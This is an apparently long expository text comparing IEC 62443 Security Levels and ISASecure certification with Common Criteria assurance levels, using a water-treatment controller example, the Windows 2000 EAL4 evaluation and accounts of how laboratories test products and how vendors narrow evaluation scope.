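Part 3-3 defines each Security Level by the attacker that a system should withstand. ISASecure's guide gives the definitions as follows.

| Level | Protection against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | intentional violation | simple | low | generic | low |
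| SL 3 | intentional violation | sophisticated | moderate | specific to industrial control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | intentional violation | sophisticated | extended | specific to industrial control systems | high |

An operator who types a command into the wrong screen would fall under SL 1. A former contractor with a grudge and some tools from the internet might belong at SL 2. At SL 3, the attacker understands industrial equipment. The attacker at SL 4 has the same kind of skills and means, but more resources and a stronger motive.

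Common Criteria scores attack potential in points, but IEC 62443 attaches no numbers to these words, so it doesn't define when "low" resources become "moderate". Its definitions also include motivation, which Common Criteria does not score.

The committee that wrote IEC 62443 has already assigned each product requirement to one or more levels, so an assessor decides whether a controller reaches SL 2 by checking it against the requirements for SL 2. This makes the result easier to reproduce than an attack-potential score. However, the claim that a controller with the required functions will stop an SL 2 attacker depends on the committee's judgement, and the assessor does not test it.

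The guide also defines a Security Level as a measure of confidence that a system is "free from vulnerabilities and functions in the intended manner", which sounds much more like an EAL. The two definitions can give different levels for the same product, since a controller may have every function on the SL 4 list and still have a serious bug in one of them. The certification schemes described below follow the list of functions much more closely than the definition about confidence.

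Plants often have another four-step scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which rates how reliably a safety function works when needed. ISASecure compares its certificate to a SIL certificate as an independent stamp of approval. The comparison could confuse buyers. DGUV (2020), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, states in its test principles that Security Levels and SILs are unrelated.

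### Seven requirements and a vector

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their requirements under seven headings, which the standard calls foundational requirements (FRs):

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is trying to connect.
2. Use control: limiting what each user can do, and recording it.
3. System integrity: protecting software and data from unauthorised changes.
4. Data confidentiality: keeping information from people who should not see it.
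5. Restricted data flow: dividing the network and limiting traffic between its parts.
6. Timely response to events: giving staff the logs and alerts they need to react.
7. Resource availability: keeping essential functions running during an attack or a failure.

A plant owner can set a different level for each heading, so the target for a zone can be a vector of seven numbers. For equipment that adds chlorine to drinking water, the vector might be {2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3}. The fourth number, for confidentiality, is 1 because the chlorine dose is not much of a secret. The last, for availability, is 3 because harm could follow if the equipment stopped. With a single number, the owner would have to either pay for confidentiality it does not need or accept too little protection for availability.

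Products have a level for each heading too. Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, a chip maker's guide for its customers, explains that the level depends on a list of component requirements (CRs) and requirement enhancements (REs), which make the basic requirements stricter. If a certificate gives a single level for the whole component, the component must meet the requirements for that level under all seven headings.

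### Target, capability and achieved levels

The standard uses Security Levels in three ways. The target level (SL-T) is what the owner wants for a zone. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product can provide when properly integrated and configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the zone has once the plant is running. In slides for the Fraunhofer research organisation, Angermeier (2021) describes how the owner sets targets for the zones, chooses products by their capability, tests the result, and then compares the achieved level with the target.

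Suppose a water company applies part 3-2 to a treatment works. It identifies the system to assess, makes an initial estimate of the risk, and divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with similar security needs, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. The company must separate its business systems from its control systems, and its safety equipment from the rest. The standard also recommends separate zones for wireless devices and for temporarily connected equipment, such as a maintenance laptop.

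If the initial risk is more than the company can tolerate, the company makes a detailed assessment. It then records the security requirements and its assumptions, and the asset owner approves them. Part 3-2 does not prescribe a method for estimating risk, so two water companies with identical equipment could set different targets and both comply with the standard.

Our company is mainly worried about former contractors with ordinary hacking tools, so it sets SL-T 2 under all seven headings for the zone that contains the chlorine equipment. It therefore needs a controller with SL-C 2. The table shows three of the part 4-2 requirements that apply. Requirements with the prefix EDR apply only to embedded devices.

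| Requirement | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 1.1, identifying human users | identify and authenticate users | also identify each user individually | also support multifactor login on every interface | same as SL 3 |
| CR 2.12, non-repudiation | show whether a given person took an action | same as SL 1 | same as SL 1 | also cover actions by software and devices |
| EDR 2.13, physical diagnostic and test ports | no requirement | prevent unauthorised use | also monitor the ports and log attempts to use them | same as SL 3 |

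The controller must meet the base requirement of CR 1.1 and its first enhancement, so each engineer must be able to have a separate account. If the controller has an interface for human users, it must also meet the base requirement of CR 2.12, but no enhancement. EDR 2.13 first applies at SL 2. It covers the ports that the manufacturer uses to test and repair the circuit board, through which an attacker who opens the case might read or replace the software. A controller with SL-C 1 could leave such a port open, but the one the company buys must protect it. It does not have to raise an alert when someone tries to use the port, because that enhancement starts at SL 3.

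Even with a controller certified to SL-C 2, the works can end up below SL 2. The operators may share one login to save time at shift changes. The controller supports individual accounts, but nobody has set them up, so the achieved level for identification is 1. The zone's target vector was {2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2}, and its achieved vector is {1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2}. The shared login also undermines the controller's non-repudiation function, since the log shows only that "operator" changed the chlorine dose.

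Other causes are unrelated to the controller's settings. A technician might enable the diagnostic port for a repair and forget to disable it. An intruder could send the controller valid commands from an old workstation in the zone that supports only SL 1. ISASecure's guide states that its product certificates establish only the capability level, and that the asset owner must add the policies, processes and skilled staff needed to achieve that level in operation.

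The achieved level can also be higher than a product's capability. An SL-C 1 controller with an open diagnostic port might be acceptable in a locked cabinet inside a guarded building. In the standard's terms, the cabinet is a compensating countermeasure. Plants keep equipment for decades, so they probably couldn't follow a rule that every old device must meet the target by itself.

Compensating countermeasures also affect what a certificate means. ISASecure's guide defines SL-C as the level a product reaches without them. Part 4-2, however, allows a component to rely on external countermeasures for some requirements it cannot meet alone, provided that its documentation describes them. A buyer should therefore check which requirements the controller meets on its own and which depend on the rest of the system.

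### Certification step by step

IEC publishes the standard but does not certify anything. ISASecure is one of the programmes that certify against it. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, a non-profit subsidiary of ISA, writes the programme's rules, and accredited laboratories carry out the assessments and grant the certificates. The three ISASecure schemes most relevant here are Security Development Lifecycle Assurance (SDLA) for a supplier's process, Component Security Assurance (CSA) for components, and System Security Assurance (SSA) for control systems.

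A supplier that wants a CSA certificate for its controller goes through four stages.

1. *Process audit.* The laboratory verifies that the supplier has a documented development process that complies with part 4-1 and keeps that document under change control. It also reviews a selection of records to see whether the supplier follows the process. This leads to an SDLA certificate, which lasts three years and can support the certification of many products.
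2. *Artefact review.* The laboratory examines the records that the process produced for this particular controller, such as its threat model and test results.
3. *Functional assessment.* The laboratory checks the controller against the requirements in part 4-2 for the level that the supplier has chosen. A device that is both, say, a controller and a network switch must meet the requirements for both types.
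4. *Vulnerability testing.* The laboratory scans every network interface with Nessus, a commercial scanning tool, using settings that ISASecure specifies. The scan looks for known vulnerabilities.

A supplier can receive an initial 12-month process certificate before it has practised the whole process, provided it shows that it is ready to carry out the activities for which it does not yet have records. According to the guide, which dates from about 2020, SDLA does not assess maturity levels. The supplier either passes or fails, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether the supplier's process is at ML 3 or ML 4.

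SSA has the same four elements and takes its functional requirements from part 3-3. The certificate gives a capability level for each security zone in the system, and the laboratory scans the components from inside their zones. A single supplier must provide the whole system, and its versions must be controlled. The treatment plant would not qualify because an integrator assembled it from several companies' products.

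Neither scheme covers the plant in operation. ISASecure now lists five schemes, four for suppliers and one for asset owners. *Evaluation planning for the asset owner*, ISASecure's planning guide for the asset-owner scheme, covers both Security Levels and maturity levels, and distinguishes a site inspection from a certification. ISAGCA also describes a Security Program Rating, which pairs a Security Level for the technology with a maturity level for the organisation that runs it, so the owner can set targets for both and compare them with the results.

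### What rises with the level

Under CSA, only the functional assessment grows substantially with the level. The ISA Security Compliance Institute states that the process certificate has no level, and that the artefact review and vulnerability scan are the same at all four levels except for how much risk from known security issues the supplier may leave. An SL-C 4 controller must have more security functions than an SL-C 1 controller, so the laboratory has more functions to check, but it does not study the design more deeply or spend longer trying to break in.

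The separation between process and level in ISASecure's certificates is fairly recent. Version 2.0.0 of its earlier scheme for embedded devices, which remained valid until February 2019, required a more rigorous assessment of the supplier's software development at levels 2 and 3. Version 2.1.0, which took effect in February 2018, aligned the scheme with the published part 4-1 and made the process assessment the same at every level, again except for residual risk.

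The laboratory's own testing has also narrowed. It used to send the device malformed messages (fuzz testing) and floods of network traffic to see whether the device's essential functions kept working. Part 4-1 now requires the supplier to run such tests, and the laboratory inspects the supplier's test records. The supplier can test earlier and more often than a laboratory could, but the buyer no longer gets an independent result.

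A uniform process is practical because suppliers usually develop many products in the same way, so one audit can cover all of them. Running a separate process for each Security Level would create more paperwork and more opportunities for mistakes. The uniform process also sets a high minimum. Even the supplier of an SL-C 1 controller must model threats, carry out penetration tests and handle reports of flaws, whereas no EAL requires suppliers to handle flaw reports.

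The drawback appears at the upper end of the scale. SL 4 refers to an attacker with extended resources and specialist skills, but the CSA laboratory does not try to attack the controller as such an attacker would. A Nessus scan can identify an outdated web server with a published flaw, but it is unlikely to find a new flaw in the supplier's own login code, the kind a well-funded attacker would look for. The supplier's penetration testers may find it, but part 4-1 does not require them to work harder on a product intended for SL 4.

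CERT@VDE's *IEC 62443* (2020) raises a similar concern in an article on a test scheme from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association. Components need the right technical capabilities, and their makers must also implement these so that they resist attacks and misconfiguration. According to the article, such implementation cannot be taken for granted.

To earn AVA_VAN.5 in Common Criteria, by contrast, a product has to withstand the laboratory's own attempts to break it. Such a product may have few functions but be more secure, within the scope of its vendor's claims, than an SL-C 4 controller. The controller will probably be more useful to a plant that needs all the functions on the SL 4 list. A buyer with a serious adversary would want both the functions and the attack testing, and neither scale provides both.

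ISASecure's newer *IIoT Component Security Assurance (ICSA)* scheme keeps the same arrangement with fewer levels. It covers industrial devices that connect directly to untrusted networks such as the internet. Of its two tiers, Core starts from the SL 2 requirements and Advanced from the SL 4 requirements. The process audit has no tiers, and the artefact review and scan differ between tiers only in the residual risk they allow.

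The Core tier drops two of the SL 2 requirements and adds eight from SL 3 or SL 4, plus a few of its own. This suggests that the standard levels did not fit such devices well. A device on the internet apparently needs strong authentication and monitoring even if its owner would otherwise be content with SL 2. A vector could express some of that, but a product label with seven numbers would be hard to use in a purchasing contract.

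### The evaluation methodology

Common Criteria has had a shared methodology for evaluators for most of its history. IEC 62443 got a comparable one for components only in January 2025, six years after part 4-2. The new document, part 6-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), gives evaluation criteria for each requirement in part 4-2 and for the Security Level requested. Certification bodies, vendors and plant owners can all use it.

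The evaluator first reviews the setting in which the supplier expects customers to use the component, the threat model, and the choice of requirements. If the supplier has decided that a requirement does not apply, or that the surrounding system will meet it, the evaluator looks for the justification at this stage. The evaluator then examines the evidence, including design documents, user guidelines, test reports and the independence of the testers.

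IEC also covers components that rely on their surroundings to meet a requirement. For each technically applicable requirement, the evaluator should look for documentation showing whether it is "met by component" or "met by system integration". If it is met by system integration, the supplier must provide guidelines for integration and maintenance, and must document the defences it expects in the surroundings. For example, if the chlorine controller needs a locked cabinet, the water company should be able to find that in the documentation before installing it.

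Part 6-2 borrows directly from Common Criteria's methodology, including its distinction between "check" and "examine". It is less prescriptive about attacks, since it does not specify tools for vulnerability or penetration testing.

The document treats compliance with part 4-1 as a prerequisite and does not evaluate the supplier's process. Its definitions connect the two scales at one point, by defining an "artefact" as evidence from a process that the supplier has applied at ML 3 or ML 4. A supplier with written procedures but no experience of using them has no artefacts in this sense. An evaluation that relies on artefacts therefore assumes a practised process, even though maturity is not part of the resulting Security Level.

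Part 6-1 has the opposite emphasis. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), the European edition, describes it as a method for evaluating companies against part 2-4, which sets requirements for service providers such as integrators. The criteria and the examples of acceptable evidence depend on the maturity level, and the table of them fills well over a hundred pages in IEC (2024).

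Neither document provides a method for auditing a product developer against part 4-1. Those audits still follow the rules of individual programmes such as SDLA, so process certificates from different programmes may not represent the same amount of checking.

### What each level grades

The water company's controller could have an EAL4 certificate, a capability level of SL 2 and a supplier at ML 3. None of these numbers can be worked out from the other two, and a higher number on one scale cannot make up for a lower number on another. The table's SL entries on laboratory work describe ISASecure's component scheme.

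| | EAL | SL | ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | depth of examination | the attacker that the protections should withstand | how well established the process is |
| What it applies to | the Target of Evaluation | a component, system, zone or conduit | a supplier's or service provider's practices |
| Scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4, with a separate value possible for each of seven headings | 1 to 4 |
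| What a higher level adds | design evidence, process requirements, more testing, stronger attacks from EAL4 | more and stricter security functions | proof that staff use the process, then measurement and improvement |
| What can stay the same | the product's security functions | the supplier's process and the laboratory's vulnerability scan | the list of process requirements, and the product |
| What a high level can hide | few protections, or the wrong ones | undiscovered flaws in the protections | a product with weak protections |

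## How the scope of an evaluation is set, and how it is narrowed

The vendor writes the Security Target and so largely decides what the laboratory examines. A buyer who sees only the assurance level can therefore be misled about the evaluation's scope, even if every statement on the certificate is true.

### Ways to narrow an evaluation

If the firewall vendor wants an EAL4 certificate with as little trouble as possible, it can draw the TOE boundary around the parts that are easy to evaluate, such as the filtering software and the local login, and leave out the cloud console. Some exclusions are reasonable. Patel describes vendors who draw the boundary too wide and then have to give the laboratory design evidence for a bundled library they did not write. He blames most bad boundaries on marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible, or consultants who look for the smallest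 claim a laboratory can evaluate.

The vendor can also assign functions to the "operational environment", which is everything outside the boundary. If the Security Target states that the customer's directory server checks administrators' passwords, authentication becomes an assumption and the laboratory does not test it. In Patel's view, each delegation may be sensible, but enough of them leave little of substance for the laboratory to evaluate.

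Assuming that all authorised users cooperate can rule out attacks by insiders, just as assuming that the network is guarded can rule out the attack on the firewall's login page.

The vendor can also narrow the evaluation through the firewall's settings, for example by having it evaluated with remote management switched off, although most customers will switch it on. The instructions for setting up the evaluated configuration are often in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and Patel notes that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

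Finally, the vendor can advertise "EAL4" without mentioning the claims behind it. None of these steps requires the vendor to lie. It is unclear how often vendors do these things, because Patel describes recurring failures but doesn't say how common they are.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

The best-known example is Windows 2000. In a press release of 29 October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that the operating system had been certified at EAL4, augmented with flaw remediation, for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system. The press release lists several of them, including virtual private networking and single sign-on, but does not name the Protection Profile.

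That profile was the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), which the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to replace the Orange Book's C2 class. It is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It is explicitly not meant to protect against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. It includes nothing specific to networks and requires only EAL3.

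Microsoft's contractor SAIC prepared the *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), and SAIC's laboratory also carried out the evaluation. The Security Target takes its assumptions from the profile. The right-hand column of the table gives hypothetical examples of ordinary use that would violate them.

| What the Security Target assumes | Use that would break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment | an employee tries to read the payroll files |
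| Administrators are competent, careful and not hostile, and follow the manual | an administrator skips a step to save time |
| Every system that Windows communicates with is under the same management and security policy | a server accepts connections from the internet |
| The computers are in facilities with controlled access | a salesman takes a laptop home |

SAIC lists e-mail services, certificate authority services, web-based applications and firewall functions as outside the evaluation, though customers used them. A public web server was excluded both because web applications were outside the boundary and because the visitors' computers were not under the same management.

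The evaluated configuration was also limited to three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, running on eight named models of Compaq and Dell computers. The Security Target describes one of the editions as suited to notebook computers, but none of the eight models was a notebook.

### Shapiro's critique

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that an EAL is useless to a buyer who does not know the requirements behind it. A customer might need software that always paints the screen black, but a vendor could build software that very reliably paints it red and get that evaluated at EAL4. Shapiro thought the accurate label for the Windows result was "CAPP/EAL4", which includes the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP) that Windows was evaluated against. He took the profile to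 mean that customers should not connect the system to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from a developer they could not fully trust.

He put much of the blame on the profile. He acknowledged that CAPP was the most complete operating system profile available at the time, so Microsoft may have had nothing better to use. He also thought commercial Unix-like systems would do no better against it. He had a stake in the argument, since he was building a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

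Shapiro went too far when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation did not have to examine the software at all. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) records that the evaluators installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each, and wrote tests of their own, partly for areas they thought the suite had missed or covered badly. A few days after the announcement, Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, himself described the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 as significant, because evaluators examine the design documents at EAL4.

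The warning about insiders is also less clear-cut than the profile suggests. NIAP calls the expected setting "a relatively benign environment", but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the security controls. The Security Target, however, assumes that users cooperate. Perhaps both documents were written with curious colleagues in mind rather than determined spies, but a buyer who read them together would have had to guess that.

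The EAL4 certificate was reasonable evidence that logins, file permissions and audit logs worked as claimed on a centrally managed office network. Microsoft had also added claims beyond CAPP, including file encryption and the protection of data sent between parts of the evaluated system. For a company that wanted to run a public web server, the certificate was evidence only about the underlying operating system, under conditions different from the company's own. This was a serious gap because, as David Chizmadia observed in a remark Shapiro quotes, evaluations usually "choke on the networking" rather than on basic operating system features.

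### Public documents and private readings

Microsoft disclosed the evaluation's limits in the Security Target, which gives the exclusions on page 5 and the assumptions on pages 13 and 14. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification mentions CAPP and its descent from C2. Another Microsoft page, *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, gives the exact versions covered.

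MCPmag's *Security Advisor* (2003), a column for Windows administrators, defended the certificate by arguing that Common Criteria certifies only that a product has the features its vendor advertises and that an administrator can configure it to meet a profile, not that it will meet a buyer's needs. The buyer has to decide whether those features are the right ones. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, similarly complained that people overstate what an EAL implies about security.

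The defence answers the charge of concealment, but it leaves buyers with a lot of work, because the Security Target is about a hundred pages long and much of it is in Common Criteria's own notation. Even specialists find the public record hard to use in bulk. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) wrote 472 search patterns for *sec-certs* to extract basic facts from the published certificates, reports and Security Targets.

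The level, on the other hand, is easy to repeat. In a 2005 message quoted on an Apple mailing list (Rex, 2005), Brian Raymond complained that the Windows 2000 certificate gave people "ammunition" against anyone proposing Linux or Mac OS X. Apple had just received EAL3, and in his experience that was not enough. He told readers to look up CAPP if they wondered how Microsoft had reached EAL4. This is one person's experience, but it fits how Microsoft advertised the result. Later that year, after Microsoft had new products evaluated against CAPP, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) was still reminding readers that the profile mattered more than the level.

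### Boundaries that moved

The scope of an evaluation can change while it is under way, and the published documents sometimes show it, as in two examples from Patel. A Security Target in the Canadian scheme has a revision note that reads "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", where ORs are observation reports, the formal queries raised during an evaluation. The certification body seems to have pushed the vendor to include more. The Security Target for Red Hat's JBoss application platform records that requirements were removed in one revision and components were added to the TOE in a later one.

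The Windows 2000 report gives more detail. Windows did not meet two of CAPP's requirements as written, and NIAP explains in an appendix why it accepted the product anyway.

One CAPP requirement called for both a way to search the audit log afterwards and a filter that records only selected events. Windows had only the search. NIAP decided that the profile's authors had meant to require one or the other, but that the Common Criteria format gave them no way to write "either". The profile's revision history mentions only that an earlier version added both methods, which does not settle what the authors intended.

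The other requirement was to test that the hardware underneath the operating system works correctly. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this did not apply because they had included the hardware in the TOE, which left nothing underneath it to test. NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion". Widening the TOE boundary had removed a requirement, so a buyer cannot assume that a larger TOE always means a more demanding evaluation.

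Both decisions may have been correct, but they also show that a laboratory and a vendor can argue together for a less demanding interpretation of a profile, and that the outcome depends on how firmly the scheme responds.

### Exact conformance

For years Protection Profiles were optional. Jarvis observed in 2004 that they had not caught on as their designers had probably hoped, partly because they took a lot of time and effort to write. In October 2008 the American scheme still accepted products that complied with either a US government profile or EAL4 (NIAP, 2008), so a vendor could in effect offer a high assurance level in place of a standard set of requirements.

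The scheme then switched from EALs to Protection Profiles, as NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* confirms. *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a page by the equipment vendor Black Box, dates the switch to 2013. Since then, a product evaluated in the United States has had to conform exactly to a profile for its type of technology.

Accounts of the reasons for the change come mainly from companies with a commercial interest. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, attributes it partly to an "arms race" towards higher levels that made evaluations slower and more expensive. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the security vendor Forum Systems, claims that vendors typically chose a narrow TOE and then advertised the level without mentioning the TOE.

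Under exact conformance, the profile determines most of what the vendor used to decide. If the profile for firewalls requires encrypted remote administration, the vendor cannot leave it out or assign it to the customer's network unless the profile allows that. The vendor can still choose, but only among the profile's options. Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, set out the rules for these options after a trial that began in 2017. CC:2022 made exact conformance part of the standard.

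The tests are also prescribed. The general methodology covers what evaluators must check for any kind of product, while a profile's supporting document describes the tests for one product category. ND iTC, the technical community for network devices, requires evaluators to use its supporting document in every evaluation against its profile. To test a claim about encryption, for example, the evaluator offers the device one algorithm at a time and compares the algorithms it accepts with the list in the Security Target.

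A vendor could still choose a profile that covers only a minor part of its product, which NIAP addressed with a new rule in February 2025. atsec's *understanding policy letter 12 core functionality*, a laboratory's explanation of the rule, quotes NIAP as requiring the profile to include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". A firewall vendor, for example, could therefore not rely on a profile that covers only the firewall's login page.

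### Collaborative Protection Profiles

Other countries took up part of the American approach through collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs), which international technical communities write for use in many national schemes. All the member nations of the recognition arrangement agreed on the idea at a meeting on 17 September 2012, according to CCRA (2012). The *vision statement*, in a copy published by Japan's IPA, called for a cPP wherever several manufacturers were writing their own Security Targets for similar products, so that results would be comparable and reproducible at a reasonable cost.

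The plan limited mutual recognition to EAL2 for products evaluated without a cPP. Two nations objected, but the new arrangement included the limit. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* states that the agreement ratified in September 2014 covers certificates based on cPPs, and otherwise only assurance components up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation. A country can still issue an EAL5 certificate, but the other members do not have to recognise the assurance above EAL2 under this arrangement.

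### Comparable products or graded depth

Exact conformance lets a buyer compare two firewalls properly, because both have met the same requirements under the same assumptions and passed the same prescribed tests. Two EAL4 certificates did not guarantee that the firewalls had any of this in common.

The drawback is that a vendor can no longer use the certificate to show that its product withstood closer examination. In the evaluations Patel describes, the vulnerability analysis goes no deeper than at EAL1. A firewall that could survive months of expert attack would get the same certificate as one that could not. Patel advises vendors whose products face stronger attackers to buy deeper testing separately, but there is no agreed scale for the results.

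Exact conformance can also keep extra features out of an evaluation. Microsoft added file encryption to the claims in CAPP, and the laboratory evaluated it. Exact conformance would have excluded it unless the profile had offered it as an option, so the certificate would have covered less of the product. Some products don't fit the assumptions in the profile for their category. Patel mentions a profile that assumes a self-contained appliance but is applied to software that depends on a host computer.

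The trade-off looks worthwhile for ordinary commercial products, because buyers learn little from a level that rests on different claims for each vendor. It looks worse for products such as smart cards, because their attackers may have expert skills and special equipment, and much of what buyers need to know is how thorough the attack testing was.

Exact conformance also relies on a good profile. The weak assumptions in the Windows 2000 case came from the NSA's profile, and a vendor that followed CAPP exactly would have inherited all of them. They were already old, and Shapiro suggested reading the profile's "moderate" level of risk as "low" because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists CAPP with a date of March 2013, which is probably when it was withdrawn. If a profile is revised too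 slowly, every product in the category is evaluated against the same outdated threats.

### Scope in IEC 62443 claims

Under IEC 62443, a supplier has less freedom to choose its functional claims, because a controller certified at SL-C 2 cannot omit user authentication. The supplier can still influence the scope in other ways.

One way to narrow the scope of an evaluation is to limit which components it covers. A supplier might certify its controller but not the engineering software that customers use to program it. An attacker who takes over that software could change the controller's program using valid commands, and the controller's certificate would still be accurate.

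Compensating countermeasures can also narrow an evaluation's scope, much as delegation to the operational environment does. If the controller relies on a separate gateway to authenticate users and the integrator never installs it, anyone on the plant's network may be able to change the chlorine dose. The documentation that part 6-2 calls for should warn the integrator, but the integrator still has to read it and buy the gateway. Before part 6-2 appeared, evaluators had no such common rule.

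A single overall level can also hide differences between the seven headings. For example, a brochure might call a controller with the capability vector {3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3} "SL 3 capable", although it reaches only SL 1 for data confidentiality. A certificate with a single level would have to give SL 1. This is safer, but a water company that cares more about availability than confidentiality might then reject a suitable controller, so it should ask for all seven numbers.

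These examples are derived from the standard's rules, not from documented cases. Windows 2000 is easier to study because researchers can compare its Security Target, profile and validation report. To find out how often IEC 62443 certificates mislead buyers, they would need to compare suppliers' advertising with evaluators' records of what each component left to the integrator.

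## What laboratories test, who pays them and who checks them

Once the Security Target sets the scope, a laboratory tests whether the product does what the document claims. The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, and a certification body then reviews the laboratory's work. Critics argue that this arrangement rewards lenient laboratories. How lenient a laboratory can be depends largely on how much discretion the tests allow.

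### From the box to the certificate

Suppose the firewall vendor ships a unit to an American laboratory for evaluation against a Protection Profile. According to Patel, an evaluator first follows the vendor's manuals to put the firewall in its evaluated configuration. This setup tests the manuals as much as the firewall. Steps may be missing, or newer firmware may have renamed a menu, and sometimes the evaluator has to reset the device to its factory settings and start again.

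The evaluator then runs the tests that the profile's supporting document prescribes. Most involve deliberate errors, such as presenting the firewall with defective security certificates, sending oversized packets, entering wrong passwords, and trying to choose settings that the firewall should refuse. Some tests require a restart because settings do not always survive one. For each test, the laboratory keeps evidence, typically a network traffic capture and screenshots, and records the software build and configuration tested.

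The laboratory also carries out a vulnerability analysis. The evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the firewall, then tries to exploit them.

The laboratory records its verdicts and the supporting evidence in an Evaluation Technical Report. Reviewers at the national scheme read it and send questions back to the laboratory. When they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target and a shorter Certification Report. It does not publish the technical report, so buyers do not see the detailed record of the tests.

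An evaluation against an EAL leaves more to the vendor, who writes the test plan.

### Patel's nine classes of failure

Patel sorts the problems into nine classes, which roughly follow the order of an evaluation. The examples below are his, slightly simplified.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the TOE boundary is too wide or too narrow, or the vendor assigns too much to the environment | the vendor has to supply design evidence for somebody else's library |
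| Profile conformance | the product cannot meet the profile that the vendor chose | the profile requires local storage of audit records, and the appliance has none |
| Requirement coverage | the product behaves differently from the Security Target | the document lists twelve sets of encryption algorithms, and the device offers nine |
| Evidence | documents or test records do not support the verdict | nobody can connect the stated version number to the firmware on the test bench |
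| Cryptography | the vendor makes exact claims about parts it did not build | an algorithm's validation certificate applies to a different processor |
| Test coverage | the tests reach less of the product than a buyer would suppose | the evaluator can test the device fully as a server but not as a client |
| Vulnerability analysis | buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | the search misses an outdated library that nobody had listed |
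| Guidance | the manuals do not lead to the evaluated configuration | the manual omits the step that saves a setting, and a restart undoes it |
| Drift | the product or its settings change after certification | an administrator enables an old algorithm for one old program and leaves it on |

Patel attributes seven of the nine to decisions the vendor's own staff made, often years before the evaluation. In cryptography, for example, the firewall's keys depend on a source of randomness, which often sits inside a chip from another company. The profile requires the vendor to explain where the randomness comes from, but the chip's supplier may refuse to document it. The assessment also needs more raw output than a small device can store, so evaluators have used scripts to move the data off the device in pieces.

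He blames the other two classes, vulnerability analysis and drift, on the evaluation model. This does not quite fit his stated rule of including only failures that a product team could have prevented.

The study draws on the standard, profiles, published evaluation documents and earlier research, and on Patel's work at one laboratory under one national scheme between 2019 and 2021. It gives no frequencies, and the strength of its evidence varies by class. For scope, profile conformance, cryptography, vulnerability analysis and drift, it relies mainly on published documents. For the other four classes, including evidence and test coverage, the documents mainly corroborate what Patel learned at the laboratory. He had the least direct experience of vulnerability analysis.

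### Why some tests are more thorough than others

A profile prescribes a test for every requirement, which makes test coverage look complete. But Patel argues that the same requirement can be easy to test in one situation and very hard in another.

The firewall acts as a server when an administrator logs in to it from a laptop, and as a client when it sends its logs to another machine. The certificate records the same pass for both roles, but the client role is harder to test. To test the firewall as a server, the evaluator connects from a computer that has the necessary tools and changes one parameter at a time. To test it as a client, the evaluator has to make the firewall start the connection, and it may have no command for doing so with the right parameters. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device and run them there.

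Some requirements concern failures that nobody can cause from outside the product. For example, the firewall should not start if its self-test fails. To test this, the laboratory may need the vendor to supply a special build in which the self-test can be made to fail, and it is then testing software that customers will never run.

The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time, such as a single encryption algorithm or policy. This works well for catching false claims but poorly for finding flaws that arise from combinations. For example, a firewall might reject a revoked security certificate on a new connection but accept it when the same user resumes an old session, and no prescribed test covers that combination.

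Patel attributes this to constraints on testing, not to lazy evaluators. A profile's tests have to suit every product in the category, so they tend to cover only what all the products can do. Engineers also decided how testable each product would be long before anyone planned an evaluation.

Another difficulty is that a correct refusal is much harder to prove than a successful login. Suppose the evaluator tries to log in remotely with a wrong password and the firewall refuses. The traffic capture contains an encrypted exchange followed by a closed connection, which an unrelated fault could equally well have caused. The screen does not display the password either, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes to know why the connection closed.

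The reason for a refusal matters because a device that rejects a defective certificate because of some other error has not passed the test. It also matters because most security requirements prohibit something, and evidence for these is the hardest to obtain. Patel suggests that products record the reason for each refusal in a log or an error code. The log is probably safer, since a detailed error message could also help an attacker.

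### How hard the laboratory tries to break in

In the profile-based evaluations that Patel describes, the analysis assumes an attacker with only basic attack potential, though buyers may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the firewall. The evaluator also searches for publicly known flaws by name, so if the firewall contains an old encryption library and nobody tells the laboratory, the evaluator has no reason to look up that library's flaws.

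This analysis is harder to prescribe than the functional tests. The methodology can require evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but it can't specify how to discover an unknown flaw. Their success depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left in the schedule. Two laboratories could follow the same rules but put in very different amounts of effort, so a vendor's choice of laboratory could matter most here.

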